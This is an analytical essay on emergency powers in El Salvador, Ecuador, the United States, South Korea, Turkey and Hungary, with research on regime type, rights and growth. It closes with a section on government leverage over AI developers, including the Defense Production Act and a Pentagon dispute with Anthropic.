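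El Salvador's emergency began in March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days. It allows the police to hold suspects for 15 days before they see a judge, and the authorities have detained more than 80,000 people. Each approval lasts 30 days, and the emergency was still in force in January 2026, so the legislature must have renewed it more than 40 times. President Bukele's party won 54 of the legislature's 60 seats in 2024, more than Ackerman's 80 percent rule would require.

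Again, it is hard to blame the emergency for everything that followed, because the same party had dismissed the country's constitutional judges and attorney general in May 2021, ten months before the emergency began. The emergency gave an already dominant president the power to detain people on a huge scale, with few institutions left to check how he used it.

Supporters of concentrated power can point to El Salvador, where the official murder rate fell from about 18 per 100,000 people in 2021 to about 2 in 2024. The rate had been falling for several years before the emergency, and human rights groups have documented widespread abuses, but few people doubt that mass arrests broke the gangs' hold on many neighbourhoods. This is serious evidence that emergency powers can protect people. It does not show whether the government could have achieved most of the same reduction while giving suspects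 a lawyer and a prompt hearing.

Ecuador has used similar powers with much less success. President Daniel Noboa declared a national emergency in January 2024 after a gang leader escaped from prison. Ecuador's constitution limits an emergency to 60 days with one 30-day extension, and this one ended in April. Three weeks later Noboa declared another in five provinces, and he has since declared more. Ecuador's president can get around the time limit by declaring new emergencies, a loophole that Ackerman wanted to close. El Salvador's legislature instead keeps extending the same emergency.

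In October 2025 Noboa declared an emergency in ten provinces, this time after clashes between protesters and the security forces. The public had accepted emergency powers for use against gangs, but the government could now use them against demonstrators. The killings had also continued. According to Tobin, Reuters reported later that month that the campaign against the gangs had split them into rival groups and contributed to a rise in violence.

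Tobin links repeated renewals to problems that governments have failed to solve, which fits Ecuador well but El Salvador less well. El Salvador's legislature was still renewing the emergency every month after the murder rate had fallen to a small fraction of its earlier level.

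## When legislatures, courts and officials have stopped an emergency, and when they have not

South Korea's legislature ended an emergency within hours in December 2024, while El Salvador's has kept renewing one. In the United States, the Supreme Court took about a year to strike down tariffs a president had imposed under emergency powers. In Turkey and Hungary, emergency rule lasted for years. It is useful to compare these countries by who had the power to block the executive, how fast they acted and what the executive did next.

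### Why American emergencies rarely end

In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four emergencies, the earliest from 1933, still gave presidents access to about 470 special powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the Act, the president declares an emergency alone but must name the statutes he intends to use and renew the declaration every year. As the main safeguard, Congress could end an emergency at any time by a majority vote in both chambers, without the president's signature.

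That safeguard lasted seven years, until the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot change people's legal rights by a vote that bypasses the president. The case concerned a former student whom the House of Representatives had voted to deport. In 1985 Congress therefore amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can sustain the veto and keep the emergency going. Ackerman's escalator would instead let a minority end an emergency.

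In 2019, Congress refused President Trump most of the money he wanted for a border wall, so he declared an emergency and used military construction funds. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with twelve of his fellow Republicans in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

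The Act also sets deadlines so that party leaders cannot ignore a resolution to end an emergency. But in March 2025 the House majority passed a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for the emergencies behind Trump's first tariffs, so the deadline for a vote could not arrive.

More than 40 emergencies remain in force, mostly because of how the United States imposes sanctions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president freeze foreign assets and block trade, but only after declaring an emergency. Congress usually supports the sanctions, and ending the emergency would end them. President Jimmy Carter declared the first emergency under the act in November 1979, after Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency ever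 since.

Most of these emergencies have little effect on daily life in America, so the total overstates how much of the government relies on emergency powers. But they have made it routine for presidents to control foreign commerce by declaring an emergency.

### The tariff ruling

In early 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to tax imports from almost every country. He could change the rates whenever he liked. That April he raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent, and the next day to 125 percent.

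On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and a tariff is a tax. The government relied on a provision of IEEPA that lets the president "regulate" importation. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the statute mentions neither tariffs nor duties, and that the government could not name any law in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. That provision also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. In IEEPA's almost fifty years, no other president had used it to impose a tariff.

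Roberts and two other justices also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it hands over a power of great economic or political importance. They refused to make an exception for emergency laws. They noted that the government's reading would let a president gain unlimited tariff power by making a declaration that no court may review, and that only a veto-proof majority in Congress could stop him. The other three justices in the majority thought the statute's ordinary meaning was enough to decide the case. As a result, no majority endorsed a general rule about emergency statutes, and the Court did not decide whether the trade deficit was an emergency.

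In the main dissent, which two other justices joined, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports. An appeals court had upheld President Richard Nixon's 10 percent tariff of 1971 under an older law, and Congress had then reused that law's wording in IEEPA. Kavanaugh also thought it odd that a president could ban every Chinese import but not charge a $1 tariff on one. Roberts answered that one lower court's narrow decision had not settled what the words meant, and that tariffs differ from bans because they raise revenue.

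Kavanaugh predicted that the ruling might not restrain presidents much, because other laws also allow tariffs. He has largely been right. On the day of the ruling, Trump announced a 10 percent tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days. Congress could have extended it, but Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, thought this unlikely with an election approaching and voters unhappy about the cost of living. A trade court ruled against this tariff too, by two votes to one on 7 May, but its order protected only two importers and the state of Washington (Mondaq, *Court Of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful*).

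When the 150 days ran out, the administration replaced the tariffs again, as WTOP News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026) reports. It used Section 301 of the same Act, which covers unfair trade practices, and accused about 60 economies of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. In November it proposed further Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies. Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* shows that six of the proposed rates are identical to the emergency rates, six are slightly lower, and those for Singapore and Vietnam are higher. The November proposals are not yet in force, and public hearings are due to start on 25 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*

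The ruling still led to refunds and made it harder for the president to raise tariffs quickly. By mid-July the government had refunded $81 billion, according to China Daily's *US government refunds $81b in illegal tariffs* (2026), though Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ* reports that the government is contesting an order to repay every importer. The president can no longer raise a country's tariff overnight by declaring an emergency, and Section 301 requires an investigation, findings and public comment. But he has other quick options. Avalara's *How 2026 tariffs will impact global trade* lists 50 percent tariffs on many Canadian goods, which took effect in August under a different law.

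Posner and Vermeule would expect judges to defer to the president until a crisis had passed. The Court did not defer, perhaps because the trade deficit frightened few people. But the government kept collecting the tariffs throughout the litigation, including for almost nine months after a trade court first ruled against them.

### South Korea's six hours

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He complained that his opponents, who held 192 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly, were blocking his budget and impeaching his officials. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. But the constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it, so Yoon could succeed only if fewer than 151 of them reached the chamber and voted against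 him.

Police closed the gates, and members climbed the fences. Special forces arrived by helicopter later than planned because an officer controlling Seoul's airspace had withheld clearance three times when nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. Some soldiers broke windows to get inside, where staff blocked the corridors with furniture. Their commander later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out, but he did not carry out the order. The deputy head of the intelligence service testified that he had ignored an instruction to help round up politicians.

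At about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4:30 a.m., six hours after he had announced it.

The cabinet had a right to deliberate before Yoon acted, but he gave it no real chance to object. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that Yoon called 11 members to his office shortly before the broadcast and, according to several of them, only told them what he had decided. He told nine others too late or not at all.

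Yoon's party initially backed him and boycotted the first impeachment vote on 7 December, which therefore failed. A week later, 204 members voted to impeach him, four more than necessary. In January 2025 he used his security guards to resist arrest. The Constitutional Court removed him from office that April. It said the Assembly had been able to vote to lift martial law partly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police were slow to carry out their orders.

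In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The judges found that he had sent troops to paralyse the Assembly, according to Koo's *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*. They also rejected his complaints about the opposition as a justification. "One cannot steal a candle simply because one intends to read the Bible," they said, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026). Yoon has appealed. The court also sentenced his defence minister to 30 years and jailed the national and Seoul police chiefs, who had helped to seal off the Assembly building.

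In a separate case, prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, around October 2024 to provoke a clash that would justify martial law. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that the court reduced his 30-year sentence to 23 years on 4 December. Rules about what counts as an emergency offer little protection if a leader is willing to create one.

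### Turkey, 2016 to 2018

Turkey's state of emergency followed an attempted coup. On the night of 15 July 2016, rebel officers sent tanks into the streets and aircraft bombed the parliament building. About 250 people died resisting them. All four parties in parliament condemned the coup, and on 21 July parliament approved a three-month state of emergency by 346 votes to 115. It later extended the emergency seven times. President Erdoğan's party held 317 of the 550 seats, enough to pass every extension alone. The government also notified the Council of Europe that it was suspending some treaty rights, a step known as derogation.

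The emergency let the cabinet, chaired by Erdoğan, rule by decree. It issued more than thirty decrees, which dismissed public employees by name, closed over a hundred media outlets and let the government replace elected mayors, which it did mainly in Kurdish areas. Some decrees had nothing to do with the coup, and one included a rule on winter tyres. In July 2017 Erdoğan told foreign investors that his government was using the emergency to stop strikes.

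Turkey's parliament and Constitutional Court could both have restrained President Erdoğan after the coup attempt of July 2016. The constitution required parliament to review emergency decrees promptly, but most decrees waited months for review. In October the Court abandoned its own rulings from 1991 and ruled that it had no power to review the decrees. Police had arrested two of its judges just after the coup attempt. Parliament kept meeting, but from November the authorities jailed both leaders and other members of parliament from the main pro-Kurdish party, who were among the government's fiercest critics.

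Turkey later set up a commission to review the dismissals. It received about 127,000 applications and accepted roughly 18,000, so most people who had lost their jobs did not get them back this way.

The emergency ended in July 2018, soon after Erdoğan won an election to the new executive presidency. Within weeks, parliament wrote several emergency powers into ordinary law for three years, including powers to dismiss public employees and hold some suspects for up to 12 days before charging them. It later extended some of these powers. The president can now declare an emergency himself, though parliament must still approve it. Erdoğan declared one in ten provinces after the February 2023 earthquakes. He let it lapse after three months, a few days before a national election, although a loyal parliament could have extended it.

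### Hungary, 2020 to 2026

Hungary's parliament withdrew the government's open-ended decree powers in June 2020, less than three months after granting them, but the government declared a new emergency in November as infections rose again. When the pandemic faded, the governing party, Fidesz, used its two-thirds majority to add a war in a neighbouring country to the constitution's list of grounds for an emergency. Orbán declared an emergency over the war in Ukraine the same day, 24 May 2022.

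From November 2022, Hungary's parliament could extend an emergency by at most 180 days at a time, and only with the votes of two-thirds of the members present. This was formally stricter than Turkey's rule, but Fidesz and its ally held 135 of the 199 seats (68 percent) and could meet the threshold alone. The Constitutional Court could review the emergency decrees, but the same majority had chosen nearly all of its judges.

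Orbán's government used its powers less brutally than Erdoğan's, making no mass arrests and jailing no opposition members of parliament. Its decrees dealt mostly with the economy, but some hurt its opponents. In 2020 it diverted half of the political parties' public funding to fighting the pandemic and took car tax revenue from local councils, many of which the opposition had just won. In February 2022, when teachers were threatening to strike, it required schools to keep so many services running that a strike would have little effect.

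*Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) cites local media reports of more than 170 decrees connected with the war. Orbán's majority could have passed almost any of these measures as ordinary laws. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Magyar cancels state of emergency in Hungary* (2026), the opposition complained in 2022 that he wanted the emergency to avoid consulting parliament. That is plausible, because a decree spared the government a public debate even when it was certain to win the vote.

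Hungary's state of emergency under Viktor Orbán ended only after voters replaced his party with Péter Magyar's in April 2026. Magyar took office on 9 May and ended rule by decree five days later. Parliament had already passed a law to keep some of the measures, including farm support and limits on fuel prices, according to Europa Press' *Hungría levanta el estado de emergencia vigente desde la crisis del coronavirus*.

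A change of government can end an emergency that the new leaders campaigned against and leave another in place. Hungary has been under a "state of crisis caused by mass migration" since 2016, and Magyar's government extended it in September until the end of the year. Human Rights Watch objects in *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) that the conditions that could justify it no longer exist.

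### What separates the four cases

| Country | Who could say no | Who did, and when | What the executive did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Congress, but only by two-thirds over a veto; the courts | The Supreme Court, after about a year | Imposed new tariffs under other laws |
| South Korea | A majority of the Assembly; soldiers and officials | The Assembly, in under three hours, while some soldiers and officials held back | Lifted martial law, but the president later resisted arrest |
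| Turkey | A majority of parliament; the Constitutional Court | Neither | Put several of the powers into ordinary law |
| Hungary | Parliament; the Constitutional Court; voters | Voters, after six years | A new government ended rule by decree but kept the migration emergency |

Legislatures kept meeting in all four countries, and only South Korea's president tried to prevent it. The other leaders did not need to, because Erdoğan and Orbán had reliable majorities and Trump needed just over a third of one chamber to sustain a veto. France and Germany both require parliament to sit throughout an emergency, but such a rule is valuable mainly when the government expects to lose a vote.

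Party control clearly mattered, but in both South Korea and the United States some members of the leader's party voted against his emergency. Whether these defections made a difference depended on how many votes were needed to end the emergency. Yoon's opponents had a majority without any defectors, whereas in 2019 twelve Republican senators voted against Trump's emergency and still could not stop it. If South Korea's constitution had required two-thirds of all members to lift martial law, the 190 votes cast that night would have been ten too few.

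Soldiers and officials had the clearest opportunity to refuse when an order was plainly abnormal. In South Korea, soldiers told to drag legislators out of parliament hesitated, which gave the members time to vote. Automated forces might not hesitate. American customs officers and Hungarian officials had less reason to object, because the Americans were collecting tariffs as they always had and the Hungarians were applying new rules on prices and taxes. In Turkey, many soldiers refused to join the coup, which helped save the elected government. The purge that followed made it far more dangerous for anyone working for the state to refuse that government's own orders.

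These are four well-known cases, and other differences between the countries could explain much of the contrast. A closer comparison is South Korea in May 1980, when the constitution already obliged the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demanded it. Members planned to meet on 20 May to demand this, but troops under General Chun Doo-hwan blocked the building. The Assembly never voted, and Chun was president by September. In 1996 a court convicted him of insurrection, in the same courtroom where Yoon was later sentenced to life in prison. Officers in 2024 therefore knew that they could go to prison for helping a leader shut down the Assembly, though nobody can say how many considered this.

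## Where regime type makes a measurable difference

South Korea's legislature ended martial law in 2024, when the country was a democracy. In 1980, before it democratized, troops had prevented a vote. The contrast suggests that regime type matters in an emergency, though two episodes in one country cannot show how much. In studies of many countries, the estimated effect of regime type differs for human rights, legality and economic growth, and it depends partly on how researchers classify governments.

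### Rights that no emergency may suspend

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) is the main general treaty on human rights. It lets governments derogate from some rights, such as freedom of movement and assembly, if they formally declare an emergency and notify the UN Secretary-General. Their measures must be temporary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. Governments may never derogate from certain other rights. The CCPR Centre's *Non-derogable rights under the ICCPR* lists these, including the right to life and the bans on torture, slavery and jailing people for failing to fulfil a contract.

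The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments suspend some rights in an emergency, such as freedom of assembly, but not others, such as freedom from torture. Neumayer (2013), in *Do Governments Mean Business When They Derogate?*, tested whether governments respect that limit by comparing violations during derogations with those at other times, using a global sample from 1981 to 2008. Autocracies increased violations of both kinds of rights during derogations. Mixed regimes increased violations of some rights of each kind. Democracies showed no statistically significant change.

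The result for autocracies is striking because many already abused these rights in normal times, which left less room for their records to get worse. It also fits Bjørnskov and Voigt's finding in *Emergencies* (2022) that political freedoms suffered seriously in autocracies after natural disasters.

The result for democracies calls for more caution, because a statistically insignificant rise may still be real and the study covers only emergencies that governments reported under the treaty. The United States, for example, did not report a derogation after the attacks of September 2001, so the study does not count its torture of prisoners in the following years as occurring during a derogation.

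Research on declared emergencies, whether or not the government notified the UN, is less reassuring. *An Umbrella With Holes* (2012) examined seven non-derogable rights in 195 countries between 1996 and 2004 and judged their protection during declared emergencies to be "anemic, at best". In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) summarise their earlier work on emergencies that followed terrorist attacks. They found that in countries with Western-style democratic constitutions, governments generally became much more repressive after declaring an emergency, and further attacks became more likely. The main results also held in a sample of mostly North African and Middle Eastern countries, most of them autocracies.

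The extra attacks may simply mean that governments declare emergencies when they face a persistent enemy. But the rise in repression conflicts with Neumayer's result, which found no significant increase in democracies even for rights they can lawfully suspend. One possible explanation is that terrorism provokes more repression from democracies than the average emergency does. Democracies that notify the UN may also repress less than those that don't.

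Evidence from the pandemic gives some support to the second explanation. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) used weekly data on 139 countries from March 2020 to June 2021. Among countries at high risk of democratic decline, those that derogated were less likely to adopt abusive and discriminatory policies than those that did not, though derogating did not always protect against abuse. *Pandemic Pass?* likewise found that governments that took emergency measures without derogating were more likely to violate non-derogable rights and to set no time limit on those measures.

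This is consistent with what Neumayer found about autocracies, because a government can behave worse during a derogation than it did before and still behave better than a government that never notified anyone. It does not prove that filing a notice improves behaviour. Earlier research found that stable democracies and countries with strong courts derogate most often. A government that expects judges to hold it to the treaty has a reason to send the notice, and the same judges may stop it from going further.

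The pandemic research is also a poor test of regime type because it sorted countries by an index of how far their pandemic measures violated democratic standards. A finding that high-risk countries abused rights more would therefore be nearly true by definition.

### Emergencies that break the constitution

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) compared 853 emergency declarations with the constitutions that governed them and identified 115, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to declare emergencies unlawfully, and declarations that followed political turmoil were more likely to be unlawful than those that followed natural disasters.

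The treaty sets the same standard for every country that has joined it, whereas each constitution sets its own. A ruler whose constitution permits almost anything can do great harm without breaking it. This could distort comparisons between democracies and autocracies. Suppose 100 of each impose a curfew, and 30 in each group keep it for more than 60 days. A 60-day limit applies in 80 of the democracies but only 40 of the autocracies, and long curfews are equally common with and without a limit. Researchers would then count 24 unlawful emergencies in democracies and 12 in autocracies, even though the two groups behaved identically.

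If democracies do have stricter rules, this bias makes them look worse than they are, so the finding that autocracies broke the rules more often would understate the real difference.

### Why the pattern reversed in the pandemic

Bjørnskov and Voigt found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies during the pandemic. None of the several possible explanations fits all the evidence.

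One explanation is that a strict constitution is easier to break, because each required approval is another step that a government in a hurry can skip. In March 2020, Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people. It then argued that parliament could not meet, and imposed a state of emergency without the parliamentary confirmation that the constitution requires. The same conduct would have been lawful under a constitution that did not require confirmation. The earlier study by Bjørnskov and colleagues gives this explanation some support, since it found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them.

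However, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more permissive emergency provisions raised the risk of unlawful behaviour during the pandemic. In the earlier study, unlawful emergencies were also more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring one, at least among emergencies over domestic events. Democracies and autocracies have the same average score on the Index of Emergency Powers, which gives little reason to think that democracies have stricter emergency rules, though the index leaves out time limits.

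Permissive rules might lead to more violations because governments declare emergencies more readily when the constitution makes it easy, and each declaration is another chance to exceed the powers it grants or keep them past the deadline. In a game-theoretic model described in ProMarket, governments instead exploit gaps in a democratic constitution during emergencies and gradually erode the democracy. The economists behind the model recommend a tight framework that allows a government to restrict some liberties in an emergency. On that view, vague rules and rules that allow no restrictions are both dangerous.

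Researchers may also find violations more easily in democracies. In July 2021, Spain's Constitutional Court ruled by six votes to five that the national lockdown of March 2020 had been partly unconstitutional. The government had declared a "state of alarm", but the majority thought such severe limits on movement required a "state of exception", which parliament must authorise in advance. In a country where judges fear the government, the same violation might have gone unrecorded. This would help explain Bjørnskov and Voigt's otherwise puzzling finding that the risk of unlawful behaviour was higher in countries with better rule of law.

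The mix of countries that declared emergencies may also have mattered. Bjørnskov and Voigt expected democratic governments to gain more from a declaration than autocrats who already rule by decree, because democratic governments have more limited ordinary powers. But according to International IDEA, the strongest democracies were less likely than other countries to declare an emergency, and Swedish research reported by the science news service idw named weak democracy as one reason for declarations. The democracies in the pandemic data may therefore have been weaker than democracies in general. That alone, however, would not explain why better rule of law was associated with more violations.

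Easier detection best fits the rule-of-law result, but it would not alone explain why democracies looked better before 2020. Earlier emergencies often followed riots or attempted coups, when a ruler has an obvious reason to ignore the constitution. The pandemic gave cautious governments a reason to use powers many of them had never used before. The earlier pattern is therefore safer to treat as a finding about political crises than as a general rule about autocracies.

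### Growth under personalist rulers

Supporters of strong leaders often argue that such leaders get better results. *The Pandemic and Constitutionalism* cites the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's early view that state capacity, social trust and leadership, rather than regime type, explained which countries handled Covid-19 well. Data on economic growth cover a longer period, but they mostly reflect how a country is governed in ordinary times.

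Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, divided autocracies into two groups. In personalist autocracies, one person or a small elite holds power. In institutionalised ones, a party, an organised military or a legislature limits the ruler. The researchers estimated the following model for up to 175 countries between 1960 and 2010:

log income per head = a × autocracy + p × personalist autocracy + effects of income in the previous four years + a constant for each country + a constant for each year

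The first two variables are either 1 or 0, so a measures the difference between institutionalised autocracies and democracies, p measures the extra effect of personalism, and a + p measures the difference between personalist autocracies and democracies. The country constants account for lasting differences between countries, such as geography, and the year constants account for worldwide booms and slumps. The model includes past income because governments often fall after a downturn, and the new regime could otherwise look responsible for that downturn.

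In the first test, the estimated effect on income per head, compared with democracy, was almost zero for institutionalised autocracy and about −1 percent for personalist autocracy. A country with an income of $5,000 a head that moved from democracy to personalist autocracy would be about $48 poorer per head in the first year than if it had remained a democracy. Some of the loss would carry over into later years, because each year's income depends on the years before. The simple averages show a similar gap, with annual growth of 2.4 percent in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. Over fifty years, an extra percentage point of growth a year makes a country 64 percent richer than it would otherwise be.

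However, the result depends heavily on which rulers count as personalist.

| How the researchers identified personalist autocracies | Income in the first year, compared with institutionalised autocracies | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Power consolidation, such as how many posts the ruler holds | −0.99% | Yes |
| Power consolidation, with another definition of autocracy | −1.10% | Yes |
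| No branch of government able to veto the ruler's policies | −0.86% | Yes |
| Geddes, Wright and Frantz's categories of regime | −0.64% | No |
| Geddes, Wright and Frantz's personalism index | +0.12% | No |
| Polity's executive constraints | +0.06% | No |
| V-Dem's index of presidential power | +0.23% | No |

The growth penalty is significant in only three of the seven comparisons, and two of those use the same measure of personalism. None of the three uses the personalism index in the fifth row, which Timoneda and colleagues used to show that dictators gain power after failed coups. The evidence that personal power harms growth therefore comes from different measures than this finding.

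Measures of personalism, the degree to which one leader rules alone, often give different results for the same country. Correlations between them range from 0.12 to 0.46, and most are around 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Correlations between measures of autocracy are much higher, from 0.73 to 0.92. The personalism measures generally classify Augusto Pinochet's Chile as personalist but differ on China under Mao.

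Treating the penalty as an effect of personalism also requires assuming that, once the model has allowed for past income, nothing else that pushes a country towards personalist rule affects its economy. A civil war that brings a strongman to power and destroys factories would violate this assumption. Blattman and colleagues look for the causes of slower growth, but the causes they find also depend on how they measure personalism. When they used power consolidation, personalist autocracies had less private investment, as one would expect if investors feared that the ruler might seize their assets. When they used veto powers, fewer children went to school and more died young.

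### Elections or constraints

The growth study gives some reason to think that the important distinction is between constrained and unconstrained rulers rather than between democracies and autocracies. Whenever personalist autocracies did significantly worse than democracies, they also did significantly worse than institutionalised autocracies. Blattman and colleagues also checked that they were not just measuring how harsh an autocracy was, and found that personalism was associated with slower growth in a way that harshness was not. The two do not always go together. The Soviet Union after Stalin was thoroughly autocratic but fairly institutionalised, whereas Turkey under Erdoğan still held contested elections while power became highly concentrated in one man.

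But Polity's measure, the only one in the table designed specifically to capture constraints on the executive, shows no penalty. The similarity between institutionalised autocracies and democracies is also uncertain. In the first comparison, the estimated difference is close to zero, but the usual margin of error runs from about −0.65 to +0.71 percent, so either could have a moderate advantage.

The study also looked for personalist rulers only among autocracies, so it cannot show whether a democracy grows more slowly when a president sidelines the cabinet. It therefore does not test the claim by Kuehn and colleagues that similar processes concentrate power in every type of regime.

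For rights, the two explanations are even harder to separate. Elections may restrain a government during an emergency, but so may independent courts, which most democracies have and many autocracies lack. Neumayer's finding that mixed regimes fell between democracies and autocracies fits either explanation.

### Removing a leader who gained power in a crisis

A country can regain its civil liberties under the same leader or remove a leader without repealing that leader's laws. Bjørnskov and Voigt's study of recovery after 850 emergencies measured liberties and institutions, so it does not show how often leaders left office. They also asked whether democracies recover faster than autocracies, but the result they highlight in the introduction to *State of Emergency* concerns constitutional powers.

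Voters have removed leaders who gained enormous powers in a crisis. Churchill lost the 1945 election while Britain was still at war with Japan. In India, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency in June 1975, jailed her opponents and postponed the next election. When she held it in March 1977, she lost her majority and her own seat. Her government had also amended the constitution to limit the courts' power to review emergency declarations, but the Israel Democracy Institute notes that this change was later reversed.

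The Indian case is only partly reassuring, because Gandhi chose when to hold the election. Parliament had already extended its own term, and she could have sought another extension. Many historians think she expected to win, and her censorship may have contributed to that mistake by making public anger harder to see.

Autocrats who used a crisis to gain power have often stayed until they died or chose to leave. Trujillo dominated the Dominican Republic for three decades after the 1930 hurricane, until assassins shot him in 1961. Stevens, who survived the 1971 coup attempt in Sierra Leone, retired in 1985 and handed power to the army commander he had picked. These examples fit the idea that democracies remove such leaders more easily, but a few famous cases cannot establish the size of the difference.

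To count more cases, researchers would have to decide when to classify each country. If they classify it after the crisis, an elected leader who used the crisis to take over the courts and rig the next vote will count as an autocrat, which makes democracies look more successful than they are.

Classifying each country in the year before the crisis avoids the problem. Gandhi would count as a democratic leader, but Orbán would not, because V-Dem already rated Hungary an electoral autocracy in 2019. Orbán's defeat in 2026 would be an example of voters removing an autocrat. Both leaders held an election that the opposition could win and accepted the result, which is a better guide to whether voters can remove a leader than the country's label.

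### Which differences depend on definitions

The evidence for a difference between democracies and autocracies is strongest on rights, because Neumayer measured every government against the same treaty and found that autocracies did worse even on rights that no emergency may suspend. How well democracies respect rights is less certain, because the results change when researchers study declared emergencies instead of notified ones. Comparisons of whether governments acted legally depend on what each constitution forbids and whether anyone detects the violations. The pattern in these comparisons also reversed during the pandemic.

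None of the seven comparisons showed a significant difference in growth between democracies and institutionalised autocracies. Growth was lower under personalist rule only for some definitions of personalism. Whether democracies appear better at removing leaders who gained power in a crisis depends partly on whether researchers classify countries by their regime before the crisis or after it.

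## Whether an AI race moves power to governments or to developers

Comparisons of democracies and autocracies cover who holds power inside the state but leave out AI developers. A long AI race could move power from governments to developers, or from developers to governments.

Some people expect governments to gain power because they have police and soldiers, spend enough that almost any company wants their business, and can use laws written for wartime factories. Others expect developers to gain power because a government that seized a data centre would still need the engineers who know how to train the models inside it. Developers also know what their unreleased systems can do, and officials cannot regulate or demand capabilities they don't know about.

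The most open contest between a government and AI developers so far has been in the United States. In 2026 the US government threatened to use a Korean War-era law against the developer Anthropic, barred it from military contracts and temporarily took its newest models off the market. But American officials depend on developers for much of what they know about the strongest models.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

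The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Act therefore gives a president no power to take over an AI developer. A president who tried to do so without a statute would face a 1952 Supreme Court ruling that stopped Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

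The remaining powers mainly let the president direct what companies sell and to whom. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the president can make a company fill the government's orders first, make it accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks national defence requires. Departments routinely use the priority power but have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when officials rationed metals such as copper and aluminium.

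How far these powers reach into an AI company depends on what the government asks for.

| Demand | The government's argument | The developer's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the government before other customers | This is the ordinary priority rule | None of much weight |
| Supply the same model without contractual limits on its use | Only the terms of sale change, and the president may set conditions when he allocates services | The limits are part of the product, and no customer can buy it without them |
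| Retrain the model so that it stops refusing | The Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology | This is a new product, and the choices made in training may be protected speech |

Rozenshtein considers the priority power well established. He thinks neither side has a decisive argument about contractual limits, though the breadth of the allocation clause favors the government. Forced retraining would be the hardest for the government to defend. The regulations let companies reject orders for things they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Courts have also become wary of presidents who claim vast powers under vague old statutes, as the tariff case showed.

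A threat to issue an order under the Act may work even if no judge ever rules on it. Refusing such an order can be a crime, so a company that receives one will most likely comply under protest and ask a court to block it within days. A company might well give in to the threat to avoid that fight.

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and Congress let them lapse as recently as October and November 2025. They were next due to expire on 30 September 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the text of a stopgap spending bill, moved the date to 11 December. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the president signed the stopgap in early September. Unless lawmakers changed the 11 December date, Congress has only days left to renew the powers.

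A House committee has voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would let presidents put government orders first only to address a declared national emergency, a declared disaster or a public health emergency. This limit might restrain a president less than it seems to, because he can declare a national emergency alone and veto a resolution from Congress ending it.

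### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon first accepted, and later objected to, contract terms that barred the use of Anthropic's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted that condition by that Friday.

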